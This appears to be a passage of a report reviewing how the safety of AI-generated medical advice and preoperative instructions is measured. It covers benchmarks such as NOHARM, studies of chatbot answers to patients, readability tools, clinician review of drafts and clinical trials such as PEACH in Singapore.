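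Suppose a patient on a blood thinner is due for surgery, and the physicians agree on three appropriate actions: stop the blood thinner five days before (weight 24), test kidney function (weight 8) and bring a list of medicines (weight 1). They also agree that another chest X-ray would be mildly harmful (weight 1). Answer A covers the blood thinner and the kidney test but adds the X-ray. Answer B covers the kidney test and the list and adds nothing else.

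| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Recall, every action equal | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Precision, every action equal | 2/3 | 2/2 |
| **F1, every action equal** | **0.67** | **0.80** |
| Recall, weighted | 32/33 | 9/33 |
| Precision, weighted | 32/33 | 9/9 |
| **F1, weighted** | **0.97** | **0.43** |

Without weights, the answer that forgets the blood thinner looks better. With them, it scores less than half as much as the other.

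The scoring can understate the danger of wrong medication instructions because an answer that names the right drug but the wrong dose or duration gets half credit. A patient told to stop a blood thinner one day before surgery instead of five may be in as much danger as one told nothing, but the answer would earn 12 of the 24 points unless the list also includes the wrong timing as a harmful action. The PEACH chatbot made this kind of mistake when it gave the wrong timing for empagliflozin.

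The weights are also hard to justify. Wu and colleagues chose them because nearby values gave almost the same ranking of systems, which is a good reason to trust the ranking but doesn't show that one severe error is as bad as 24 mild ones. Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa, whose harm scores come from models alone, have the same problem. They weight informational harm at 0.25 and privacy harm at 0.10, and recommend that clinicians and ethicists test these values in a formal study. A simpler NOHARM measure, the share of cases with at least one severe error, needs no such weights.

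### Most severe errors were omissions

Wu and colleagues tested 20 language models and four retrieval-based clinical tools. The systems made at least one potentially severe error in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases. A program that reassured every patient and recommended no tests or treatment would have made such an error in 37% of cases. The best system's rate was 92% lower than that baseline, and the worst system's was about a third lower.

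More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, and omissions made up a larger share in weaker systems. The 37% failure rate for a program that does nothing comes almost entirely from omissions, so about 37 of the 100 cases probably contained an action that all three physicians thought vital. If four-fifths of the worst system's failures were omissions, it missed a vital action in about 20 of those 37 cases.

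Telling a model to be careful may therefore make it less safe. In the first version of the benchmark, the team measured restraint, the share of a system's recommendations that were clearly appropriate rather than uncertain. Systems with moderate restraint were the safest. A prompt that made GPT-5 less restrained raised its safety score, because it had been leaving out useful actions. The same change made Gemini 2.5 Flash less safe, because it already recommended freely. If a hospital asks a model for short, cautious instructions, the model could easily leave out a warning that the patient needs.

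The four clinical tools did better than the general models and didn't differ significantly from one another, but two of the companies each claimed first place. AMBOSS's *Independent benchmark* (2026) ranks the company's own tool above OpenEvidence, Doximity Ask and Glass Health, while Mullie (2026), in *Doximity Outranks OpenEvidence, Frontier Models in Independent Stanford-Harvard Study*, puts Doximity ahead. OpenEvidence's chief executive, Daniel Nadler, objected in Fortune (2026) that a proper study wouldn't allow re-tests. Wu and colleagues disclose that they retested one system at its maker's request because it was being updated during the first test, and they show both results.

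The general result also conflicts with the *Nature Medicine* study in which general models beat OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI. OpenEvidence attacked that study too, and AusDoc's *‘Irredeemable flaws’* reports that the company accused the researchers of bias. Differences in the tests could explain the conflict. General models reached their best NOHARM scores only when the prompt asked for a complete answer, but the clinical tools did well without that instruction. A test that rewards a correct reply to a narrow question gives less weight to completeness.

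NOHARM also has ten altered versions of each case, to test whether irrelevant changes affect the advice. Systems scored lower on the versions they handled worst, and the general models' scores fell further than the clinical tools' did. With the originals, this makes 1,100 tasks, which Fortune describes as 1,100 real cases. But results for versions of the same case had a correlation between 0.5 and 0.85. Kish's formula gives a design effect between 6 and 9.5, so the 1,100 tasks carry about as much information as 116 to 183 independent ones. Wu and colleagues allow for this by resampling whole cases when they calculate confidence intervals.

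Having a second model review an answer reduced errors. A different model was a better reviewer than the one that wrote the answer, by an average of 2.6 percentage points. This fits the Singapore data, where GPT-4 tended to repeat its own omissions from one run to the next.

### Physicians with and without AI

To test whether AI helps doctors avoid these errors, Wu and colleagues ran a randomised study with 101 American physicians, mostly in internal, family and emergency medicine. Each physician wrote management plans for six cases. They could use only conventional resources, such as internet searches and reference works, for two cases, had a chat window with GPT-5.4 for another two, and could use anything for the last two. Every physician worked under all three conditions, so differences in skill could not easily distort the comparison. The team scored all 606 plans against the same lists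 of actions it used for the AI systems.

The physicians wrote better plans with AI than with conventional resources, but they still scored lower than many AI systems did alone. They often left out good recommendations that GPT-5.4 had given them. If they had added all of its recommendations to their own plans, the combined plans would have outscored both their own plans and GPT-5.4's responses to them, so the physicians were also contributing useful actions that its responses lacked. Those who used the chat sent an average of 1.8 messages per case, and sending more wasn't associated with better plans.

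Physicians may have implied some of the advice they seemed to discard. One who writes "treat for pneumonia" may take a follow-up appointment for granted, and the automated grader was strict about implied advice. This probably penalized physicians more than models, which state their advice explicitly. It may also have exaggerated the benefit of AI, if reading a detailed answer led physicians to write more detailed plans. Even so, the results don't support the assumption that a doctor who checks a model's draft will keep its good parts and remove the bad ones.

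### How far the harm figures can be trusted

The grader's strictness also affects the finding that most severe errors were omissions. Suppose a system made 100 severe errors, 80 of them omissions, but the answers implied the missing advice in half of those 80 cases. That would leave 40 omissions and 20 errors of commission, so omissions would still make up two-thirds of the total. The exact share is uncertain, but the grader would have to be very unreliable for the conclusion to be wrong.

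The list of actions creates a different bias. Draelos, Afreen and colleagues (2025) criticise HealthBench in *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* because it penalises unsafe advice only if physicians wrote down that advice beforehand, and there are endless ways to give bad advice. NOHARM's list is much longer but has the same limit. If a model invented dangerous advice that nobody had anticipated, it would probably not count, which would make errors of commission look rarer than they are.

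Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings reflect how academic medical centres practise. They tried to reduce this influence by assigning specialists from different institutions to the same case where they could, and by editing recommendations that suited only one hospital. Small edits of this kind, or added details, were needed in 61% of cases. Clinicians at a community clinic with no endocrinologist nearby might still reasonably disagree about whether a referral is vital.

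A more basic objection is that no patient was harmed in the benchmark. An error can injure a patient only if someone acts on it, and even then it often won't. If 10% of answers contained a severe error, doctors followed half of those, and one in 20 of the patients affected came to serious harm, the rate of serious harm would be 0.10 × 0.50 × 0.05, or 0.25%. Wu and colleagues agree that their figures are indicators for a selected set of cases, not rates of real events. They also argue that critics should compare the AI with the alternative, since patients who wait months for a specialist can come to harm too. This is a fair defence of using such systems, but it makes the lack of real-world rates more important, because a hospital needs them for both the AI and the alternative.

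Companies could also train their systems on the published cases. The team released 30% of the cases and kept the rest private. It then built two systems to exploit the public cases, and both scored almost perfectly on those but clearly worse on the private ones. None of the systems in the benchmark showed that pattern.

NOHARM's largest limitation for patient instructions is that it tests advice from one clinician to another. Its ten specialties also don't include surgery or anaesthesia. The figures of 2.9% and 24.6% therefore can't be applied to a preoperative leaflet. To use the same method for leaflets, a panel could list every action that matters for a set of surgical patients, rate how bad it would be to omit each one, and check the leaflets against the list.

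### Unsafe answers to patients' own questions

Studies of patients' questions come closer to that kind of text. Draelos and colleagues produced the much-cited estimate that 5% to 13% of chatbot answers are unsafe. In late 2024, they asked four public chatbots 222 questions about primary care, such as "How do you treat a baby with a high fever?" Physicians marked each answer as acceptable or problematic without knowing which chatbot had written it. They could also tag a problematic answer as unsafe if acting on any part of it could harm a patient.

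The share of answers tagged as unsafe was 5.0% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 13.1% for Llama and 13.5% for GPT-4o. Between 18% and 22% of each chatbot's answers lacked important information, so omissions were again more common than unsafe answers. One answer about a suicidal child did not advise taking the child to an emergency department. Several recommended water for a sick or constipated child without warning that water can kill a young infant. Asked about breastfeeding after surgery, a topic directly relevant to discharge instructions, Llama replied that "most anesthetics and pain medications are safe", though opioids can slow a baby's breathing.

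Only one physician graded each answer, so it is unknown how often a second would have agreed. Draelos and colleagues estimate that if 5% of answers were unsafe, the 43 million people who ask chatbots medical questions each month would receive over two million unsafe answers. This estimate depends on people's questions resembling the test questions, but the team had chosen questions that ask for advice because these carry the most risk. The researchers also expect physicians to give unsafe answers far less than 5% of the time, but they have no data on this.

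The chatbots in that study are now old. Two studies from autumn 2026 tested newer ones with more raters.

*Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* (Xiao, Liao and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 on 150 questions about breathing and lung disease. The study scored accuracy and safety separately, because an answer can explain a disease correctly and still tell someone who needs an ambulance to wait for an appointment. Major safety errors occurred in 3.3% of ChatGPT's answers, 6.0% of Gemini's and 10.0% of Grok's. The two main raters agreed closely on these errors (kappa 0.91).

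The separate safety score made little difference to the pass rate. Across the three chatbots, 375 of 450 answers were accurate and complete apart from minor omissions, and 365 of those also met the other requirements for an acceptable answer. The accuracy scale already penalised missing essentials, so most unsafe answers failed on accuracy. But it didn't show which failures were dangerous. Of the 85 unacceptable answers, 29 contained a major safety error.

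Emergencies made up a third of the questions, far more than in ordinary use. ChatGPT-5.5 made four major errors on the 50 emergencies (8%) and one on the other 100 questions (1%). If emergencies were 5% of real questions, its overall major-error rate would be 0.05 × 8% + 0.95 × 1%, or about 1.4%, instead of 3.3%. The rate for emergencies would still be 8%, but that estimate is uncertain because it is based on only 50 questions (Wilson interval 3% to 19%).

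In *Safety, accuracy, empathy and information quality of six large language models* (Yu, Huang and colleagues, 2026), five clinicians rated six chatbots' answers to 42 questions about diabetic kidney disease. A majority judged 30 of the 252 answers (11.9%) potentially unsafe. Nine of the 30 gave incomplete information about a medicine's purpose, monitoring or side effects, and six gave fluid advice that wasn't tailored enough to the individual. Doubao, a Chinese chatbot, set daily fluid limits by stage of kidney disease, as low as 600 to 800 mL, without asking about urine output, swelling or heart failure. The researchers rated the risk from the 30 answers low to moderate, so the 11.9% can't be compared directly with NOHARM's figure for severe errors.

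The six chatbots differed clearly in accuracy, with median scores from 3.6 to 4.8 out of 5, but their shares of unsafe answers did not differ significantly. Each chatbot answered 42 questions, and ChatGPT gave three unsafe answers while Doubao gave seven. A sample of this size could easily have missed a real difference, and Yu and colleagues warn against concluding that the chatbots are equally safe.

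| Study | Questions | Raters per answer | What counted as unsafe | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draelos and colleagues | 222 on primary care | One | Any part that could harm a patient who acted on it | 5.0% to 13.5% |
| Xiao and colleagues | 150 on lungs and breathing, a third of them emergencies | Two, with a third for important disagreements | An error that could change behaviour and raise the risk of serious harm | 3.3% to 10.0% |
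| Yu and colleagues | 42 on diabetic kidney disease | Five, by majority | Potentially unsafe for the patient | 7.1% to 16.7% |

The table can't show whether chatbots have become safer since 2024 because the definitions and questions differ too much. Harder questions can produce much worse figures. CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time* describes a test of five chatbots in February 2025 on cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. HealthDay (2026) reports that 19.6% of the answers were "highly problematic" and that the researchers included topics prone to misinformation.

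Test format also matters. Jia, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *OpenEvidence errs on the safe side in a structured test*, cite a benchmark in which ChatGPT Health, a consumer version of ChatGPT, underestimated the urgency of 51.6% of true emergencies. Kucharski, in *Benchmark bickering*, cites a re-run of the same cases in which the model could reply naturally and ask questions. It asked for more context in over 80% of the apparently worrying cases. Draelos and colleagues found that the most common problem was failing to ask about the patient's history, but they too accepted only a first reply.

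Grading a single reply may be unfair to a chatbot that can ask follow-up questions, but it is the more realistic test for written instructions. A woman reading her discharge instructions at home can't tell the model that she is breastfeeding, so the sheet has to include the warning about opioids or someone has to ask her before she leaves.

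## From approved text to what patients and clinicians do

An expert panel judges a text, but whether the text helps a patient depends on several later steps. Someone has to give the system the right facts about her, such as which tablets she takes. A clinician may change the draft. She then has to understand the instructions, remember them on the right day and follow them. Suppose 95% of a clinic's instruction sheets are correct, 80% of patients understand theirs, and 90% of those follow it. About 68% of patients would then do the right thing (0.95 × 0.80 × 0.90). Making every sheet correct would raise that only to 72%. These percentages are invented because few evaluations measure anything beyond whether the text is correct.

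### Readability formulas and checklists

Researchers usually estimate how well patients will understand a text without asking any patients. The Flesch-Kincaid grade level estimates how many years of American schooling a reader needs:

grade = 0.39 × (words / sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables / words) − 15.59

The sentence "Stop empagliflozin three days before surgery" has six words and 13 syllables, which gives it a Flesch-Kincaid grade of 12.3, the end of secondary school. "Stop this pill three days before surgery" has seven words and 10 syllables and scores 4.0. The second version is easier to read, but a patient who takes four pills can't tell which one to stop. Changing "three days" to "one day", the PEACH chatbot's mistake, leaves both grades the same. The ambiguous line in the Singapore answer key, "no clear water up to 2 hours before the operation", scores about grade 6, a common target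 for patient leaflets.

In the Patient Education Materials Assessment Tool (PEMAT), human raters answer yes-or-no questions about whether a leaflet is understandable (for example, does it use everyday language?) and actionable (for example, does it name at least one thing the reader can do?). Each score is the percentage of applicable questions answered yes. Ma and colleagues had six models write surgical leaflets, used 11 questions on understandability and five on actionability, and treated 70% as the pass mark.

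DISCERN has 16 questions, each rated from 1 to 5, about how reliable a publication is and how well it describes treatment choices. A leaflet scores higher if it covers benefits, risks, alternatives and the option of no treatment, but a rater can give full marks for a description of risks without checking whether the risks listed are correct. The tool also suits leaflets about treatment decisions better than instructions, since a sheet on fasting has no alternatives to describe.

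The measures can contradict each other. In the study by Ma and colleagues, Claude Opus 4 had the highest average PEMAT score for understandability, 88%, but also the highest (worst) Flesch-Kincaid grades, from 11.6 to 18.9. Grok-4's leaflets had grades between 6.3 and 7.4. Clear organisation raises a PEMAT score but doesn't affect the Flesch-Kincaid grade. However, the two PEMAT raters had medical backgrounds and would hardly notice long words that a patient would struggle with. No patients read the leaflets, so the study can't show which measure better reflected what patients would understand.

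### Experts and patients on the same leaflets

In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Preoperative Patient Education in Superior Capsular Reconstruction*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) asked both specialists and patients to rate LLM-generated text. Superior capsular reconstruction uses a graft to stabilise a shoulder with a large tendon tear. Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro each answered 11 common questions and wrote one leaflet for patients to read before giving consent, all in Chinese. The three specialists rated the answers and the leaflets. The five patients, who had already had the operation, rated only the leaflets.

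| Rating | Claude | GPT-4 | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts on the 11 answers, overall (of 10) | 9.03 | 9.24 | 9.88 |
| Experts on the leaflet, PEMAT | 79% | 91% | 100% |
| Experts on the leaflet, DISCERN's overall question (of 5) | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Patients on the leaflet, overall (of 10) | 6.80 | 7.20 | 8.80 |

Both groups mostly preferred Gemini. They disagreed about Claude's leaflet, which got the highest total DISCERN score from the experts, though the difference could be due to chance, and the lowest rating from the patients. A possible reason is that Gemini's leaflet scored only 1 out of 5 on the DISCERN question about describing the benefits of treatment, while the other two scored 4. People who have already had an operation may not miss an account of its benefits.

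Patients may also not notice that the alternatives are missing. All three leaflets got the lowest possible score for explaining what happens without treatment and for making clear that other treatments exist. A patient deciding whether to consent needs to know both, so the patients' approval doesn't show that the leaflets are adequate for consent. Nor does the experts' approval show that the leaflets are clear, and nobody asked the patients questions about what they had read.

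The statistics are fragile because only five patients took part. Liu and colleagues report that patients rated the educational quality of Gemini's leaflet significantly higher than Claude's, 4.00 against 3.60 (p = 0.02). If each patient gave one rating, those averages mean two of the five gave Claude a 3 instead of a 4, and the test named in the paper gives p ≈ 0.13. The two-point gap in overall satisfaction is harder to attribute to chance.

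The readability analysis also appears to be reversed. The average number of characters per clause was 36.4 for GPT-4 and 28.1 for Claude, and Liu and colleagues took the higher number to mean better readability. But longer clauses are normally harder to read, and their combined measure was based on the Fog Index, which is higher for harder text. If higher scores mean harder text, Claude's text was the easiest of the three to read, yet patients liked Claude's leaflet least.

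### When people put the questions themselves

A hospital generating a leaflet can start from the medical record, but a member of the public asking a chatbot for advice has to decide what to type. In February 2026, Bean and colleagues, a team led by the Oxford Internet Institute, published a study in which they gave each of 1,298 British adults one of ten medical scenarios, ranging from a common cold to gallstones. In *The weakest link in AI health advice is the patient–AI model conversation* (2026), Flashman, the chief digital officer of the organisation Patient Safety Learning, calls it the largest user study yet of chatbots giving medical advice to the public and locates the main weakness in the exchange between the person and the model.

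Most of the tests in the earlier sections leave that exchange out, because the researchers put the whole case or a well-formed question into one message. A user may omit the decisive symptom, or receive the right suggestion among several and pick another. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time when it has every fact and 40% of the time when a key one is missing. If 60% of users mention the key fact, the model will be right for 70% of them (0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 40), even if no one misreads a reply. Written scenarios may overstate how well such systems work, since participants have the facts in front of them, though participants also don't feel the pain that a real patient would mention first.

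Clinicians also leave out patient details. When Ke and colleagues tested PEACH with staff at Singapore General Hospital, two users pasted in only a heading, and the chatbot asked for more information both times. A third user gave little more than a patient's age, high blood pressure and an old liver scan, and asked whether the patient needed an ECG. PEACH recommended one, and the graders marked the answer wrong because the chatbot should have asked for more information.

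*Conversational AI Establishes Patient Understanding Before Clinician Contact* (Ke, 2026) reports a later randomised trial of PEAR, a chatbot that explains the risks of anaesthesia in several languages using information retrieved from hospital consent materials. Of 130 adults awaiting surgery, half used PEAR before the standard consultation and half had only the consultation. Patients then rated, from 1 to 5, their understanding of the risks, their confidence in the plan, and their ability to recall and explain the main risks.

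Unlike the first Singapore study, this trial had a preset margin of half a point either way. The differences between the groups were −0.03, −0.05 and 0.12, and all three confidence intervals fell inside the margin. This is sound evidence that the two groups felt equally well informed, but weaker evidence that they were. Patients only rated their own ability to explain the risks, so someone who wrongly believed she could drink water in the last two hours before surgery could still give herself a 5.

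Both groups also saw a clinician before the final ratings, so the equivalence result doesn't apply to the chatbot alone. Ke points out that PEAR users' scores before the consultation did not differ significantly from the other group's scores after it, but the lack of a significant difference doesn't by itself establish equivalence. PEAR saved 19.3 minutes per patient across consultation and documentation. Clinicians found inaccuracies in the documentation for 16.9% of encounters, all minor or moderate, which would be 11 patients if the percentage refers to the 65 who used PEAR.

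### A trial before kidney stone surgery

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured patients' anxiety in *Comparison of preoperative education by artificial intelligence versus traditional physicians*. At a hospital in Dongguan, China, 75 adults due for surgery on urinary stones had a standard consultation 12 hours before the operation. The researchers then randomly assigned 25 patients each to a question session with ChatGPT (running GPT-4o), with the Chinese chatbot Ernie Bot, or with a urologist. Patients completed a short anxiety questionnaire four times, and the researchers counted a score above 9.5 as anxiety.

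| Median anxiety score | ChatGPT | Ernie Bot | Urologist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the session | 14 | 13 | 14 |
| Straight after it | 10 | 12 | 9 |
| 3 hours before surgery | 12 | 14 | 10 |
| 3 hours after surgery | 8 | 12 | 6 |

The urologists calmed patients most. Cohen's d is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of scores, and researchers usually call 0.8 a large effect. The urologists' advantage over ChatGPT was 1.3 straight after the session and 1.5 three hours before surgery. ChatGPT's advantage over Ernie Bot at those times was 1.1 and 1.7. By three hours after surgery, the gap between the urologists and Ernie Bot had reached 4.4. Effects that large from one conversation are somewhat suspect. Patients knew who or what had taught them, although the staff who assessed the outcomes did not. No group had the standard consultation alone, so the trial's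 results can't separate the benefit of a session from patients' relief that surgery was over.

Better understanding did not come with more reassurance. The median rating for patients' understanding was 8 with ChatGPT, 7 with a urologist and 4 with Ernie Bot. Pain three hours after surgery differed little, with medians of 2, 2 and 3 out of 10 respectively, though the urologists' patients had statistically the least pain.

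In Zhang and colleagues' study, specialists who reviewed the sessions found three errors in ChatGPT's group and none in the other two. But patients using ChatGPT asked a median of 23 questions each, against 10 for Ernie Bot and 11 for the urologists. Three errors in roughly 575 answers is about 0.5%. At that rate, each of the other groups would have had one or two errors, so the counts barely distinguish the three groups. The results don't describe the errors, so readers can't tell whether any was dangerous.

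No patient had an adverse event related to the education. The published outcomes don't include surgical complications, postponed operations, or whether patients fasted and took their medicines correctly. The trial was also a weak test of medication advice. Patients' questions included "Should I stop aspirin?", but even a correct answer may come days too late when given 12 hours before surgery. Every participant was in the healthiest anaesthetic risk class, so few would have needed the more difficult rules.

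### How well clinicians catch errors

Liu and colleagues and Ma and colleagues both conclude that clinicians must check a model's text before patients see it. PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes an experiment by Biro and colleagues (2025) that tested whether such checking works. Twenty primary care physicians received 18 patient messages with drafted replies and edited each reply before "sending" it. Four of the drafts contained errors. According to epocrates, a medical reference service, 13 to 15 participants (65% to 75%) failed to deal with them adequately. Medical Economics reports that all but one physician sent at least one reply containing an error.

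This was a simulation with invented patients, and doctors may be more careful with real ones, or less careful when they are busy. If 2% of instruction sheets contained a serious error and reviewers missed 70% of those, 1.4% of patients would receive a sheet with a serious error. That would be 350 people a year in a clinic the size of Singapore's, which sees about 25,000 patients annually.

Reviewers can become worse at catching errors after a run of correct suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced readers and from 82.3%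 to 45.5% among the most experienced. Wrong suggestions were far more frequent in the experiment than in most of the systems described in this report, which suggests that a reviewer who sees one bad draft in fifty could be even less alert to it. But text may be easier to question than a category on a scan, so the figures don't transfer directly.

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, however, reports some evidence against doctors copying a chatbot's assessments. It compared specialists' notes for patients who had and hadn't used the chatbot before the visit, and a classifier could not reliably tell the two sets apart. But those doctors saw the patients themselves, so they had more to compare the assessments with than a doctor who approves a discharge sheet at a desk. Reviewers can also leave out correct advice, as physicians in the NOHARM trial did with good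 recommendations from GPT-5.4.

Careful checking reduces the time that drafts save, which is the main reason for using them. In *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation*, a pilot trial at Kyoto University Hospital, 17 eye doctors completed discharge summaries and referrals for simulated patients. Those who edited drafts finished a summary 59 seconds sooner on average, but the confidence interval ran from 151 seconds faster to 32 seconds slower, and their referrals took longer. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes an analysis of 146,000 conversations between patients and primary care physicians. The researchers conclude that physicians may spend longer editing a draft than writing the reply themselves.

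*Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) reports that 75 health professionals at a New York health system used 19.4% of the drafts they were given. The software wrote a draft for every message, including the 80% that received no reply. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that staff in other live pilots also used few drafts. They edited nearly all of those they used and saved time inconsistently, although many felt less burdened.

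Low use protects patients from bad drafts, but it also means favourable ratings of unedited drafts describe text that few patients receive. *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* makes a similar point about a well-known comparison in which professionals preferred a chatbot's answers to physicians' in 78.6% of evaluations. The chatbot's answers were much longer, the raters weren't patients, and nobody measured health outcomes. The review concludes that such ratings justify only a small supervised study, in which a clinician reviews every draft.

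### Four stages of testing, and how far PEACH has gone

A hospital can gather evidence for a safety claim in stages, each testing something the previous stage couldn't. PEACH is a useful example because it has progressed further through these stages than most systems for surgical patients.

In the first stage, silent running, the system answers real questions but can't influence care. Five nurses and five junior doctors in the Singapore clinic made their decisions as usual and only then asked PEACH their questions, 80 in all. The researchers later ran each question twice more. PEACH got 78 of the first 80 answers right, and 232 of all 240.

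Ke and colleagues report four hallucinations, which they define as departures from guidelines that could harm a patient, but their list of hallucinations contains eight wrong answers. Two of these told a patient with arthritis to stop methotrexate unnecessarily. Four of the eight were rated as potentially causing major harm, so the published rate of 1.7% probably counts only those. Counting all eight gives 3.3%. Singapore General Hospital used the lower figure, "less than 2 per cent", when it announced the results.

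The announcement also gives an accuracy of about 98%, which the researchers calculated after correcting the empagliflozin rule. They evidently reran only the empagliflozin question and added its three correct answers to the old results, for 235 out of 240 (97.9%). They found this significantly better than 95% (p = 0.018), but they counted the three runs of each question as three separate questions and included the question that prompted the correction. With one answer per question, the score after the correction is 79 out of 80 and the p-value is about 0.09.

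The abstract reports that PEACH sped up decisions in 95% of cases, but the table shows that this figure combines "yes" and "neutral" ratings. The two junior doctors who gave the ratings may have found it helpful much less often.

Silent running can find errors in answers to real questions without risk to patients, as it did with empagliflozin, but it can't show what staff will do with an answer. PEACH's first answer differed from the senior anaesthetist's recommendation in five of 58 cases, and in live use staff might have followed either one.

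The second stage is supervised use. The Straits Times' *AI chatbot to help SGH save money, time with pre-surgery assessments* (2025) dates PEACH's soft launch to December 2024. A randomised crossover trial followed in January and February 2025, with 14 physicians and 272 patient encounters. The hospital reports that PEACH cut documentation time by nearly six minutes for each patient of medium complexity, and that doctors rated its safety 4.94 out of 5. It projects that PEACH will save over 600 hours of junior doctors' time a year. Singapore's Health Sciences Authority approved PEACH based on this trial and the silent one.

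*Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, a critical review, is much less favourable about the same trial. PEACH didn't significantly reduce documentation time overall. The six-minute reduction came from a subgroup, and the yearly savings came from a model. The trial's researchers also moved into the comparison group 26 encounters in which doctors could have used PEACH but didn't. Doctors may skip the tool for patients who are unusually simple or unusually urgent, so moving these cases partly undoes the randomisation. The trial measured documentation, and neither study measured what happened to patients in surgery.

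Supervised use needs complete feedback to be informative. The same review describes a tool that identifies surgical patients who need shared care with a medical team. The tool assessed 6,193 cases, but physicians gave feedback on only 17% of them. Its sensitivity of 0.94 applies only to those cases, and physicians may have been more likely to comment on some kinds of case than others. A hospital could learn more by recording every edit and override. With the staff's agreement, it could also measure how many errors its reviewers miss by planting a few known errors in drafts and intercepting them before release.

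The third stage is a randomised trial with clinical outcomes. None of the studies described here tested written surgical instructions this way, but *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of decision support in 16 Kenyan clinics. The trial randomised 103 clinical officers, practitioners with a three-year diploma, to work with or without a model that commented on their notes and plans. Experts judged the main outcome, treatment failure within 14 days.

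The officers with AI wrote better notes, and reviewers were more likely to find their diagnoses (odds ratio 1.74) and treatment plans (1.71) appropriate. But treatment failed in 2.2% of their patients, compared with 2.0% of the patients of officers without it. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds ratio for treatment failure was 0.77 in favour of AI, with a confidence interval from 0.55 to 1.08. The adjustment reversed the direction of the difference because the two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. Agweyu and colleagues conclude that any benefit is probably modest.

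Part of the explanation may be that the officers often didn't fully follow the advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 of the model's most serious alerts and judged 92% of them definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. The officers followed 19.5% of the alerts fully and 57.3% partly, and the experts considered the officers' response justified in only 28.4% of cases.

The trial can't exclude rare harm either. There were 14 deaths or hospital admissions in the AI group and 17 in the other. Agweyu and colleagues call the assistance safe in their abstract, but caution in their discussion that a lack of observed difference isn't evidence of equal safety. They would have needed more than 100,000 patients to detect modest differences in such rare events. A surgical trial could start by measuring something more frequent, such as whether patients arrive correctly fasted and have stopped the right medicines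 on the right day, which staff already check before an anaesthetic.

Monitoring, the last stage, continues indefinitely because a new model or a revised guideline can correct one answer and make another wrong. The Singapore hospital therefore needs a fixed set of cases to run after every change, with an answer key that it updates when guidelines change. The 80 silent-running questions would be a good starting set. Rerunning all 80 after the empagliflozin repair, instead of just one, would have shown whether the new wording had made any previously correct answers wrong.
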